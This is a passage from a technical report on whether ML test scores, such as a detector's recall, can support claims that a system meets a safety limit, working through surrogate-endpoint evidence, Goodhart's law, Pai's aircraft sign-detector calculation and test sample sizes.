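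Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a scale that health agencies can use to rank evidence for a surrogate. From lowest to highest, the ranks are biological plausibility, association across patients, and randomised trials in which treatments changed both the surrogate and the outcome. The argument that recall must matter because cars hit people they fail to detect is plausible, but it would rank lowest on this scale. Medical regulators often accept evidence this weak. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. For 61% of them, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

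### A near-perfect correlation that fails

Even a correlation across versions, which is the right comparison for a release decision, can leave the safety question open. Here are invented figures for five versions of a detector, in a car whose limit is one hazardous failure per million km:

| Miss rate on the test set | Hazardous failures per million km |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 8% | 41 |
| 6% | 29 |
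| 4% | 21 |
| 2% | 10 |

The correlation is 0.999, but every version of the detector fails to meet the limit, the best by a factor of ten. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, rates a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its correlation is at least 0.85, according to Weir and Taylor. These detectors would meet that standard, with a lower end of about 0.98, and still fail the limit, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how high the line is.

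The best-fitting line is:

failures per million km = 0.2 + 5 × miss rate in %

On this line, the limit corresponds to a miss rate of 0.16%. But the team has never tested a version with a miss rate below 2%, so a target of 0.16% would be an extrapolation. The line is also uncertain because it is based on only five versions. Even for a new version that missed nobody in the test, the 95% upper prediction bound is about 3.5 failures per million km. Until the team has data from much safer versions, no target on this test could therefore support a claim that a version meets the limit.

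The argument needs calibration at the target, meaning an upper bound on the risk of a system that has met it:

Pr(failure rate ≤ limit, given score ≥ target) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the chance the developer or regulator is willing to take of wrongly accepting a system. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) takes a similar view in medicine. It warns that choosing treatments to maximise a surrogate may harm patients even when the surrogate is positively correlated with their health. It judges surrogates by the quality of the decisions they lead to.

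Schultzberg derives a rule of this type for product changes. A team may release a change without a live experiment only if the probability that it fails to help users is at most α, given the measured change in score. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the condition becomes:

m(x) ≥ z × √v

- x is the measured change in score.
- m(x) is the average change in the user outcome that past changes predict for x.
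- √v is the scatter of true outcomes around that prediction.
- z is 1.28 for α = 10%.

The smallest x that satisfies the condition is called the "surrogate threshold effect", a term from medical statistics. In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support agent, the R² across past changes is 0.6 and the threshold is a gain of 2.94 percentage points. That gain predicts an improvement of 0.28 points in the share of requests resolved, with a scatter of 0.22 points. If the R² were 0.3, the threshold would be 4.84 points. Even at 0.6, the rule decides only about one change in five, and the rest still need an experiment.

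Schultzberg's rule controls the chance that a change makes no improvement. It suits a comparison with the existing system, as in GAMAB, but not a maximum failure rate, because a system's failure rate can still be above the limit after a long series of real improvements. For a maximum rate, the study has to predict the failure rate itself and add a margin for scatter.

### What a pass is worth

Many safety arguments use the score only to decide whether a system passes. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the candidates were acceptable to begin with. Take 100 candidate systems, of which 20 are acceptable. If 90% of the acceptable ones pass, that makes 18. If 30% of the other 80 pass, that makes 24. By Bayes' rule:

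Pr(acceptable, given a pass) = 18 ÷ (18 + 24) ≈ 43%

Passing raises the chance that a system is acceptable from 20% to 43%, so the score carries information, but more than half of the systems that pass are still too dangerous. For 95% of passing systems to be acceptable, no more than about 1.2% of unacceptable systems could pass.

If 60 of the 100 candidates were acceptable, the share of acceptable candidates among those passing the same test would rise to 82%. A test that has worked well for an experienced developer may therefore work much worse for a newcomer with fewer acceptable candidates.

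Estimating these figures also requires data on unacceptable systems. Developers usually release only systems that pass the test, so they observe harm in use only from those systems. Their records could show that 43% of passing systems are acceptable, but not whether passing systems are more likely to be acceptable than rejected ones, because nobody learns how much harm the rejected systems would have caused.

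### Correlations that come out too low or too high

Random error weakens an observed correlation. In Schultzberg's running example, noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in measured score effects and half of the variation in measured outcome effects. The true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If developers know the size of the noise, they can correct for it. Hazardous failures are rare, so the noise in a safety study would probably be larger.

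Other errors do not shrink with more data. Suppose an automatic grader correctly marks as good 90% of the good answers from the old version of a product but only 87% of those from the new one, perhaps because the style has changed. With Schultzberg's other figures, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test questions makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Neural networks that label street pictures could introduce the same bias if their labels favour one detector over another.

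Measuring the score and the outcome on the same data can overstate how closely they are related, because chance errors then affect both together. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 raise the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.98.

A narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation. For example, scores and safety might have a correlation of 0.9 across all the detectors on the market, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among finalists whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation would be only about 0.38, even if the regression line and the scatter around it were unchanged. The score would predict a finalist's safety as accurately as before, but the finalists would differ too little for it to separate them. A high correlation across models of very different quality, which is how benchmarks are usually advertised, is therefore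 little help in choosing between two good ones. At the extreme, when every finalist gets nearly full marks, only a harder test can tell them apart.

Filtering by score can also produce the opposite error. If a company ran live experiments only on changes that had done well on an earlier offline check, its records vary less than the full set of changes would. The standard noise correction may then subtract more variation than the records contain. In Schultzberg's example, the corrected R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. Correcting this requires modelling the filter, so someone has to know what the old rule was.

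### Confounding by general quality

Larger networks trained on more pictures tend to do better at nearly everything. Across a mixed group of detectors, a higher robustness score might therefore correlate strongly with fewer hazardous failures, even though robustness does nothing to prevent them. A team that then raised robustness alone, by adding noise to its training pictures, would get a better score but no fewer failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this structure as an ignored shared cause. The proxy and the goal are correlated overall, but the correlation disappears among cases where the shared cause has the same value.

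Schultzberg shows that the R² between score effects and outcome effects can reach 0.81 when two groups of product changes are pooled, even if the effects are unrelated within each group. This can happen when one group has low averages on both effects and the other has high averages on both. Schultzberg regards benchmark studies that compare AI models of widely different ability as the extreme case of such pooling when developers use them to judge small changes to one product.

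Comparing versions of similar size and training history removes much of this problem. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that trains many pairs of detectors, with each pair differing only in a step meant to raise the score, and compares their hazardous failures. This would be the closest equivalent to the randomised trials at the top of the medical scale.

### New models and new conditions

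Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* recounts. The therapy presumably caused harm in another way, such as clotting. Evidence for a surrogate therefore applies to the class of treatments it came from. Weir and Taylor note that trials of a different class, or in a different disease, may not count as the highest level of evidence.

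For machine learning, the hard part is deciding which systems and settings belong in one class. A detector retrained on more pictures probably resembles its predecessor. A detector with a new architecture may make different mistakes at the same score, and so may an unchanged detector in a city with more cyclists.

A study can test whether the relationship transfers by predicting failure rates for versions or cities left out of the fit. If it does, observed rates plotted against predicted rates should follow a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, within the margin of error. Schultzberg recommends the equivalent check for product changes but also shows how it can miss a problem. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the score was a poor guide. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the changes released under the rule failed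 to help users, although the rule allowed for only 10%.

### When developers optimise for the target

All the evidence described so far could be sound when a company adopts a target and wrong a year later. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and cannot be avoided with an imperfect measure. A score reflects both quality and luck, so picking the highest score partly selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. If luck and quality vary equally, a detector that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. This gap is predictable, so developers can correct for it if they know how many candidates they tried. Repeated attempts make the problem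 worse. In the example with 100 candidates, if teams may take the test up to three times without improving anything, and each result is independent, nearly all of the acceptable systems pass, along with 66% of the unacceptable ones. The share of passing systems that are acceptable falls from 43% to 28%.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with safety no longer holds. That relationship may only ever have been an approximation, or something different may happen at the extreme. In the five-version example, most failures now come from missed pedestrians. At a miss rate of 0.1%, most might come from tracking software that loses people the detector had found. Further gains in the score would then barely improve safety.

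Causal Goodhart results from the developer's own intervention. A team that removes hard-to-label pictures from the test set raises the score without changing the detector. Manheim and Garrabrant give the milder example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Pupils may do better on two tests that used to be correlated, but their scores on one become less useful for predicting their scores on the other.

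Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. If a carmaker pays a supplier by test score, the supplier has a reason to train on pictures that resemble the test. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimisation is merely useless or actively harmful depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are fairly common, the system with the highest score probably has a very large gap, and choosing it can make matters worse. To judge this risk, developers therefore need to know how large the worst gaps are as well as the average error on the test, and the worst gaps are the hardest to sample.

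Ordinary monitoring may not reveal that a target has stopped working. In a simulation by Schultzberg, a company releases changes with large score gains and runs live experiments only on those with middling gains. Partway through, large gains stop helping users, as they might if developers had learned to exploit the test. From then on, 31% of released changes fail to help, though the promised maximum was 10%. Monitoring the remaining experiments detects the break in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also runs experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise release untested, it detects the break in 96% of runs. Since a carmaker could not expose pedestrians to an unproven detector for an experiment, it could instead run random audits with safety drivers or have the new version process recordings from the road.

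### Applications to AI evaluation so far

Few studies have applied this kind of validation to AI tests. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are supposed to represent. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on medicine's experience with surrogates and proposes evaluation in stages, like the phases of a clinical trial. It holds that even a well-designed benchmark leaves some gaps between test and use.

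Schultzberg goes furthest, testing the full method on real data from the news site Upworthy's headline experiments. For 183 headline changes, a language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the experiments had recorded how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction for noise the R² was only 0.023. The release rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would still have needed a live experiment. This is unsurprising, since a clear headline need not be a tempting one. The result is weak evidence about better-matched scores, but it shows that a validation study can clearly reject a proxy.

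The amount of data needed is a more serious obstacle for safety. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule estimated from 100 past changes exceeded its permitted error rate of 5% in a fifth of cases, and one estimated from 400 changes did so in 6%. No carmaker is likely to have 100 versions of a detector, each driven far enough to reveal its rate of hazardous failures. A study of ten or twenty versions could still expose a bad proxy but would probably be too small to confirm that a proxy is good.

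### Tests for a claimed correlation

A study that claims to link a score to acceptable risk should pass each of these tests:

1. The study compares the same kind of thing that the decision is about. To support the release of a new version, it compares versions.
2. It measures hazardous failures directly, on different data from the score, and reports the error in both.
3. It includes systems with scores near the target and failure rates near the limit, so that the conclusion needs no extrapolation.
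4. For systems that meet the target, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit. If the target only decides pass or fail, the study reports what share of passing systems are acceptable.
5. The relationship holds among systems of similar general quality, and preferably in an experiment that changes the score on purpose.
6. The relationship predicts failure rates for versions and conditions that the researchers left out when they fitted it.
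7. The relationship still holds after developers have begun to optimise for the target, as random audits of passing systems confirm.

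## Deriving a model's target from a system's risk limit

A developer with two or three versions of a detector has too little data for a correlation study, but can instead calculate the score the model needs from the acceptable risk. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system and finds that its neural network needs a recall of 0.9.

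The system helps pilots avoid taxiing into airport areas marked with "No Entry" signs. A network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign, and further software uses several images to determine whether one is present. If so, a controller alerts the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai's calculation covers only the alert. The calculation is a worked example, and Pai did not test a real detector against the resulting figures.

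### Why ordinary aviation software has no failure rate

Aviation guidance sets a maximum average probability for each failure condition, meaning a state that affects the aircraft or the people on board, with lower maximums for worse effects. Engineers divide this maximum among the hardware parts but give no share to software, because the industry's guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for it. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from records of similar pumps, but software fails because someone made a mistake, and it fails again whenever it receives the same input while in the same state.

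The guidelines therefore regulate how developers work. Each piece of software has a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the team must look for and correct mistakes. Level A, the strictest, applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic.

The assurance level depends on what the software is used for. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes several uses for one kind of airport sign detector. If the detector only shows pilots the signs it has found, its failures have minor effects, because the pilots are still watching the scene and controlling the aircraft. If its output helps steer an autonomous aircraft, it may need level B or A. The paper's own version is intended to meet level C.

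A trained network also gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the case against failure probabilities seems to apply to it. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for setting a probability anyway. Some faults very probably remain in any trained model, and there are good statistical methods for estimating how often the inputs that trigger them will occur.

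Pai defines a model's failure probability much as Burton does, weighting each input by how often it occurs, so the chance comes from the inputs. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical limit for machine-learning components.

### From the alert to the sign detector

Pai classes a malfunction of the alert as "minor", which covers slight losses of safety margin and slight increases in the crew's workload. The limit for a minor failure condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one failure in a thousand hours. The limit is this lenient because the pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is only a backup in case they are distracted.

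Engineers divide the limit using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to its possible causes. Here the event is a malfunction of the alert, which may fail to sound when it should or sound when it should not. The causes include a faulty warning system, a faulty controller, other hardware failures, and a wrong result from the sign-detection component. Any one of these is enough to cause the malfunction, so when their probabilities are small, the total probability is roughly their sum. The shares of the limit assigned to each cause must therefore add up to no more than the limit.

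By convention, the bottom level of a fault tree contains only random hardware failures. Pai also includes the sign-detection component, arguing that its error rate is a real probability once the mix of inputs is fixed. Errors in the conventional software stay out of the tree and are handled through development assurance levels.

The detector's share of the system's risk limit is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai takes this figure from a 2024 safety assessment of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. A fault tree can confirm that a set of shares adds up to the system's limit, but many different sets would pass that check. Engineers choose among them partly by rules of thumb, so a different team could reasonably have given the detector half or twice as much.

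Pai then halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs on an average flight. Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, which works if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. But the limit is per sign, and it depends on the airport. If an aircraft passed eight signs per flight, the limit for each would be 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The limit covers two kinds of error, failing to confirm a real sign and confirming one that isn't there. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and so allots the whole 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

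### From the sign to a single image

The detector has 12 chances to find each sign, one per image. This number depends on the detector's speed and on how soon the aircraft must begin to slow down. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the detector must work from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

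The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12

- i is the number of images in which the network misses the sign.
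- C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images those are. There are 792 ways to choose seven.
- pⁱ is the chance that the network misses the sign in all of the chosen images.
- (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the chance that it finds the sign in all the others.

Setting the result equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solving for p gives about 0.124, the highest miss probability the limit allows. Pai rounds this down to a target of 0.1, which is a recall of 0.9. With p at 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

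These two figures correspond to the two thresholds in Burton and colleagues' formula. Pai applies 0.124 to the model's true error rate over all the images it could receive, which makes it a contract performance. The 0.1 applies to the error rate on a test set, so it is a measurement target. The gap between them allows for sampling error in a test, which Pai calculates would need about 26,400 independent images.

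The confirmation rule affects the target as much as the risk limit does. By the same formula, requiring five detections instead of six would raise the permitted miss probability to about 0.17, and requiring seven would lower it to about 0.08. A laxer rule makes the network's task easier but also lets through more false detections, which a calculation limited to real signs leaves out. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different formula and chose five detections with a miss probability of up to 0.19. Under Pai's formula, that combination fails about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice the limit.

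The risk limit has little effect on the target. If the limit were a thousand times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the permitted miss probability would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.044, so a recall of 0.956 would be enough even for a far more dangerous use of the detector. The effect is small because a failure takes seven misses, and multiplying seven small probabilities gives a tiny one. However, multiplying them is valid only if the misses are independent.

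### The same recall with clustered misses

Misses tend to cluster, as they did with the stop-sign detector that missed one sign in twenty entirely. If low sun behind a sign hides it in the first image, the sun will probably hide it in the second.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose 1% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because they are faded, and the network misses them with probability 0.8 in every image. For the other 99%, the miss probability is about 0.093. The average miss probability is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.093 ≈ 0.1, so recall is still about 0.9. For simplicity, we assume that misses are independent given the kind of sign.

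For an ordinary sign, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For a hard sign, the chance of seven or more misses is about 98%. The overall probability is:

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.0098

The component now fails to confirm almost 1% of signs, about 49 times the limit, and nearly all of these failures come from the hard signs. The team could not solve the problem by improving the network on ordinary signs, as the third row of this table shows:

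| How the misses fall | Average recall | Signs not confirmed | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with probability 0.1 in every image | 0.90 | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 1% of signs are hard; some misses on the rest | 0.90 | 0.98% | 49 |
| 1% of signs are hard; no misses on the rest | 0.992 | 0.98% | 49 |
| Exactly six misses for every sign | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

The last row is artificial, but it shows that low recall does not prove the component is unsafe. The third detector has by far the best score but fails about 200 times as often as the first.

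Without the independence assumption, a recall of 0.9 only loosely bounds the risk. The network misses an average of 1.2 images per sign, and a failure takes at least seven misses, so the share of signs that go unconfirmed could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%. The limit is 0.02%. To guarantee that limit however the misses cluster, the network could miss only about one image in 8,600, a recall of 0.9999. Assuming independence therefore raises the permitted miss rate by a factor of about 1,000.

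If the average miss rate stays at 0.1, the component meets its limit only when fewer than about one sign in 6,500 is as hard as those in the example. A team could easily fail to photograph any signs that rare.

### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai accepts that neither the images, which come from one video of one scene, nor the network's responses are independent, but defends the independence assumption because it is used only to set the requirements. Developers must check the finished component against those requirements on realistic, correlated images, and Pai rules out using the binomial model for that check.

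This answers the objection only if developers test whole approaches to signs. Pai's first requirement is the limit itself, which is that the component must leave a sign unconfirmed less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. The detector with clustered misses breaks that requirement while meeting the one for recall. It would pass a test on thousands of images, each of a different sign, because its recall would be measured correctly. Replaying thousands of complete approaches and counting the unconfirmed signs would expose the problem, but then the evidence that the component is safe enough is that count, not the recall of 0.9.

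Pai also argues that requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum, and that any detector satisfying them will meet the limit, because random behaviour lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong. This argument fails for recall. The detector in the example has the required recall and is much better than one that is always wrong, but it exceeds the limit by a factor of 49 because its failures cluster more than random ones would.

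Another of Pai's requirements, which might catch clustering, caps the proportion of misses in each set of 12 images at 0.187. This is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12, and it allows two misses per sign. A detector with independent misses and a recall of 0.9 would have three or more on 11% of signs, so it would regularly break the cap while comfortably meeting the risk limit. If developers instead applied the cap to the average over all signs, the clustered detector would pass because its average proportion of misses is 0.1.

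It would be better to apply Pai's formula to groups of signs. The team could require a miss probability below 0.124 for each of faded signs, signs against low sun and signs in rain, much as Herd and colleagues do for weather and light. Independence is more plausible within a narrow group than across all signs, though the groups, like Herd and colleagues' categories, would include only conditions that someone had thought of.

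Pai attaches several more conditions to the result. The camera must work normally and stay firmly mounted, no data may be lost or reordered on the way to the controller, and the scene must not contain anything the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign. The mix of inputs must also stay stable, because the miss probability changes if, for instance, an airline starts flying to snowier airports. Pai leaves robustness to unusual inputs and a full validation of the method for later work.

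The system in the example has a single chain of parts with no second sensor. This makes the example more cautious, because each part needs a stricter limit than it would in a design with a backup.

### Adding evidence from use

Kläs and colleagues assume that a fault tree has already supplied the component's limit and work out how to show that the component meets it. Their example is a stop-sign reader for a car, with an illustrative limit of 0.002 for the probability that it overlooks a sign without giving a warning. They require 99.99% confidence, so the reader must make fewer than 149 such misses in a test on 100,000 images.

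Like Herd and colleagues, they add the failures that occur outside the intended conditions, for instance when a car built for German roads crosses into France. Since nobody can test every such situation, they assume the worst, that the reader always fails there:

Pr(unsafe failure) ≤ p(test) × (1 − p(out)) + p(out)

Here p(test) is the upper bound that the test gives for the failure rate, and p(out) is the probability that the reader is outside its intended conditions. If p(out) is 0.0005, p(test) must be no more than about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. If p(out) were 0.002 or more, no test result would be good enough.

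The same reasoning would help with Pai's hard signs. Suppose the developers of the braking system admit that one sign in 10,000 may be of a kind they did not plan for, and assume that the component fails on all of these. These signs then use up half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit, and the permitted miss probability on the rest falls from 0.124 to about 0.111. Pai's target of 0.1 would still be low enough. If one sign in 5,000 were of this kind, no target would be low enough, because those signs alone would use up the limit. The weak point is the estimate of p(out). Kläs and colleagues say that developers usually can't obtain it from statistics alone and need experts to supply a suitably pessimistic figure.

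Kläs and colleagues also count evidence from measures used during operation, such as a monitor that flags doubtful answers so that the car can slow down. Existing safety arguments mostly mention such monitors without quantifying their effect, so they don't count a monitor's contribution even when the system needs it to meet the limit. The method also accounts for wrong labels in the test data. At limits this low, one wrong label in a thousand images could matter almost as much as the network's own errors.

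Putting a number on each part, as the formula of Kläs and colleagues does, also lets a developer see how much better the other parts must be if one is worse. This helps with a problem that engineers met when applying the AMLAS template, described in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). The template divides a claim of sufficient safety into claims such as sufficient data quality and a sufficiently correct model, but how good the data must be depends on how good the model is, so nobody can judge either claim alone.

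### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, cover every step from a system's safety target to evidence about its model. They first search for hazards with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers systematically consider how each part of a design could deviate from its intended behaviour. They then use a fault tree to divide the system's target among its components. To judge whether the target is acceptable, they suggest comparing it with human performance or with a system that does not use AI. They call this the most practical solution for now and doubt that a fixed method is possible while the technology is changing so quickly.

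For a component that classifies inputs, Dong and colleagues measure the probability that it misclassifies a random input. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate what share of each region the model gets wrong, and weight that share by how often the region's inputs occur in use. This weighting makes robustness results more useful to a safety argument than a proof about one picture. They applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

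Pai contrasts this estimate, which starts from data and a trained model, with a calculation that starts from the risk limit. The two are compatible, since Pai's limit could serve as the target for Dong and colleagues' estimate. But averaging over single images would not solve the clustering problem. For the detector with 1% hard signs, the weighted error rate is 0.1 even if every weight is correct. To account for clustering, the estimate would have to treat a whole approach, with all 12 images, as one input. That would match the event in the fault tree but make the space of possible inputs much larger and harder to divide.

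### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the latest final version of its machine-learning guidance, the second issue of a concept paper, in March 2024. It covers "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications", which are systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers must define an operational domain for the machine-learning part, and that this domain also guides how they select, collect and prepare its data. In a summary for aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, checks that the data are representative, performance monitoring and "a clear link to the aviation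 safety assessment".

According to Pai, the second issue proposes relating a component's performance measures to the risk limit but doesn't explain how to derive a performance requirement from the limit, which measures to choose or what values to accept. Pai's method is meant to fill this gap. Parts of it have informed a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE that is drafting an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a progress report from the two bodies, gives June 2026 as the target for publication.

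Older certification rules offer little help. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* judges the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning and turns to EASA's framework. Binding European rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

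EASA (2026), a draft third issue of the concept paper, adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a remote location or not present. Pai's starting limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour is acceptable only because a pilot on board is looking for the same signs. A Level 3 aircraft would need a much stricter limit, but under the binomial formula the stricter limit would raise the recall target only slightly.

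## How far test results reveal the real failure rate

The sign detector in Pai's example may miss at most one image in ten, and the component that contains it must leave fewer than two signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. Developers can check either figure only on a sample of inputs, which may contain a different mix from the inputs in use or be too small to reveal rare failures.

### Test inputs and inputs in use

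A test normally counts every input once, whereas Burton's definition of safety weights each input by how often it occurs. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out both calculations. In terms of failures, they are:

test failure rate = number of test inputs that fail ÷ number of test inputs

failure rate in use = Σ Pr(i) over the inputs that fail ÷ Σ Pr(i) over all inputs

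Both include only inputs that satisfy the contract's assumptions. Pr(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational domain, and Σ means "sum".

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and half of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night. The test failure rate is 3%. The same detector would miss 1.4% of pedestrians in a car that encounters 90% of its pedestrians by day, and 4.2% in a delivery van that encounters 80% of its pedestrians at night. A larger test set with the same mix would still give 3%.

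Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced training data, because they want the model to work on every category of input and may not know how people will use it. A test set from the same collection has the same balance, which may not match the mix of inputs in real use. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only for categories they have labelled and whose frequency in use they know.

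A small artificial problem shows how much the weights matter. The task, a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, was to classify points in a square. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated how often their model was wrong in each. The average error was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% when they weighted each cell by how often its points occurred.

The model got 1.8% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If the test points came from the same distribution, the simple count is more believable. One likely reason for the gap is that many cells contained no data. For those cells, the method treats the model's most common answer as correct, so a cell that the model gets entirely wrong counts as entirely right.

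### Sample sizes for rare failures

By the rule from the ISO 21448 example, about 3/p independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign therefore takes about 15,000 sign encounters, with every sign confirmed. With one failure, the number rises to about 23,700, and with two, to about 31,500.

A component that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. Even one with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a component would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. Developers who expect a few failures can plan a longer test that allows for them.

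Pai calculates a different sample size, 26,393 images, from Hoeffding's inequality. This limits how far the average of n independent measurements is likely to be from the true average, whatever the distribution of the measurements:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between the test target of 0.1 and the maximum miss probability of 0.124. If the detector misses at most 10% of the test images, we can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods would need fewer images. The usual normal approximation would need roughly 7,000 images.

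These images support a claim only about single images. Extending that claim to sign encounters assumes that misses are independent. The earlier detector that struggled with 1% of signs could pass the image test but would fail to confirm about 147 signs in 15,000 encounters.

The image test doesn't save much fieldwork either. The images must be independent, so 12 frames of one sign don't count as 12 samples, and it is safest to take only one image from each approach. At 95% confidence, Pai's formula then requires about 12,800 approaches, one for each image. The direct test requires a similar number, about 15,000 encounters, and it measures the event that matters.

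### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3/p, to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

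Stronger claims require much more driving. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if some deaths occur during testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Their argument does not rule out statistical evidence about more common events, such as the needless braking in the ISO 21448 example.

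The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Companies update their software and move cars to new cities during a test programme, so the rate may change over the 275 million miles.

### Opinions in place of single numbers

A recall of 0.98 could come from 50 pictures or 50,000. Subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain beliefs, records the difference by replacing the single number with an "opinion". An opinion has three parts that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are:

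belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary observations. To get a single estimate, engineers add belief to a × uncertainty, where a is the probability they assume before seeing any evidence, usually 0.5. The uncertainty is 0.038 with 49 successes in 50 trials and 0.00004 with 49,000 in 50,000. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability curve for the true success rate, which gives an interval for that rate.

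Herd and Burton applied this to a network that reads traffic signs. It recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. The opinion was 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty, with an interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. They suggest using the lower limit, 95.6%, as a more cautious estimate of recall. They describe the interval as a 95% interval, but the formula gives those limits for a 99% interval. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%.

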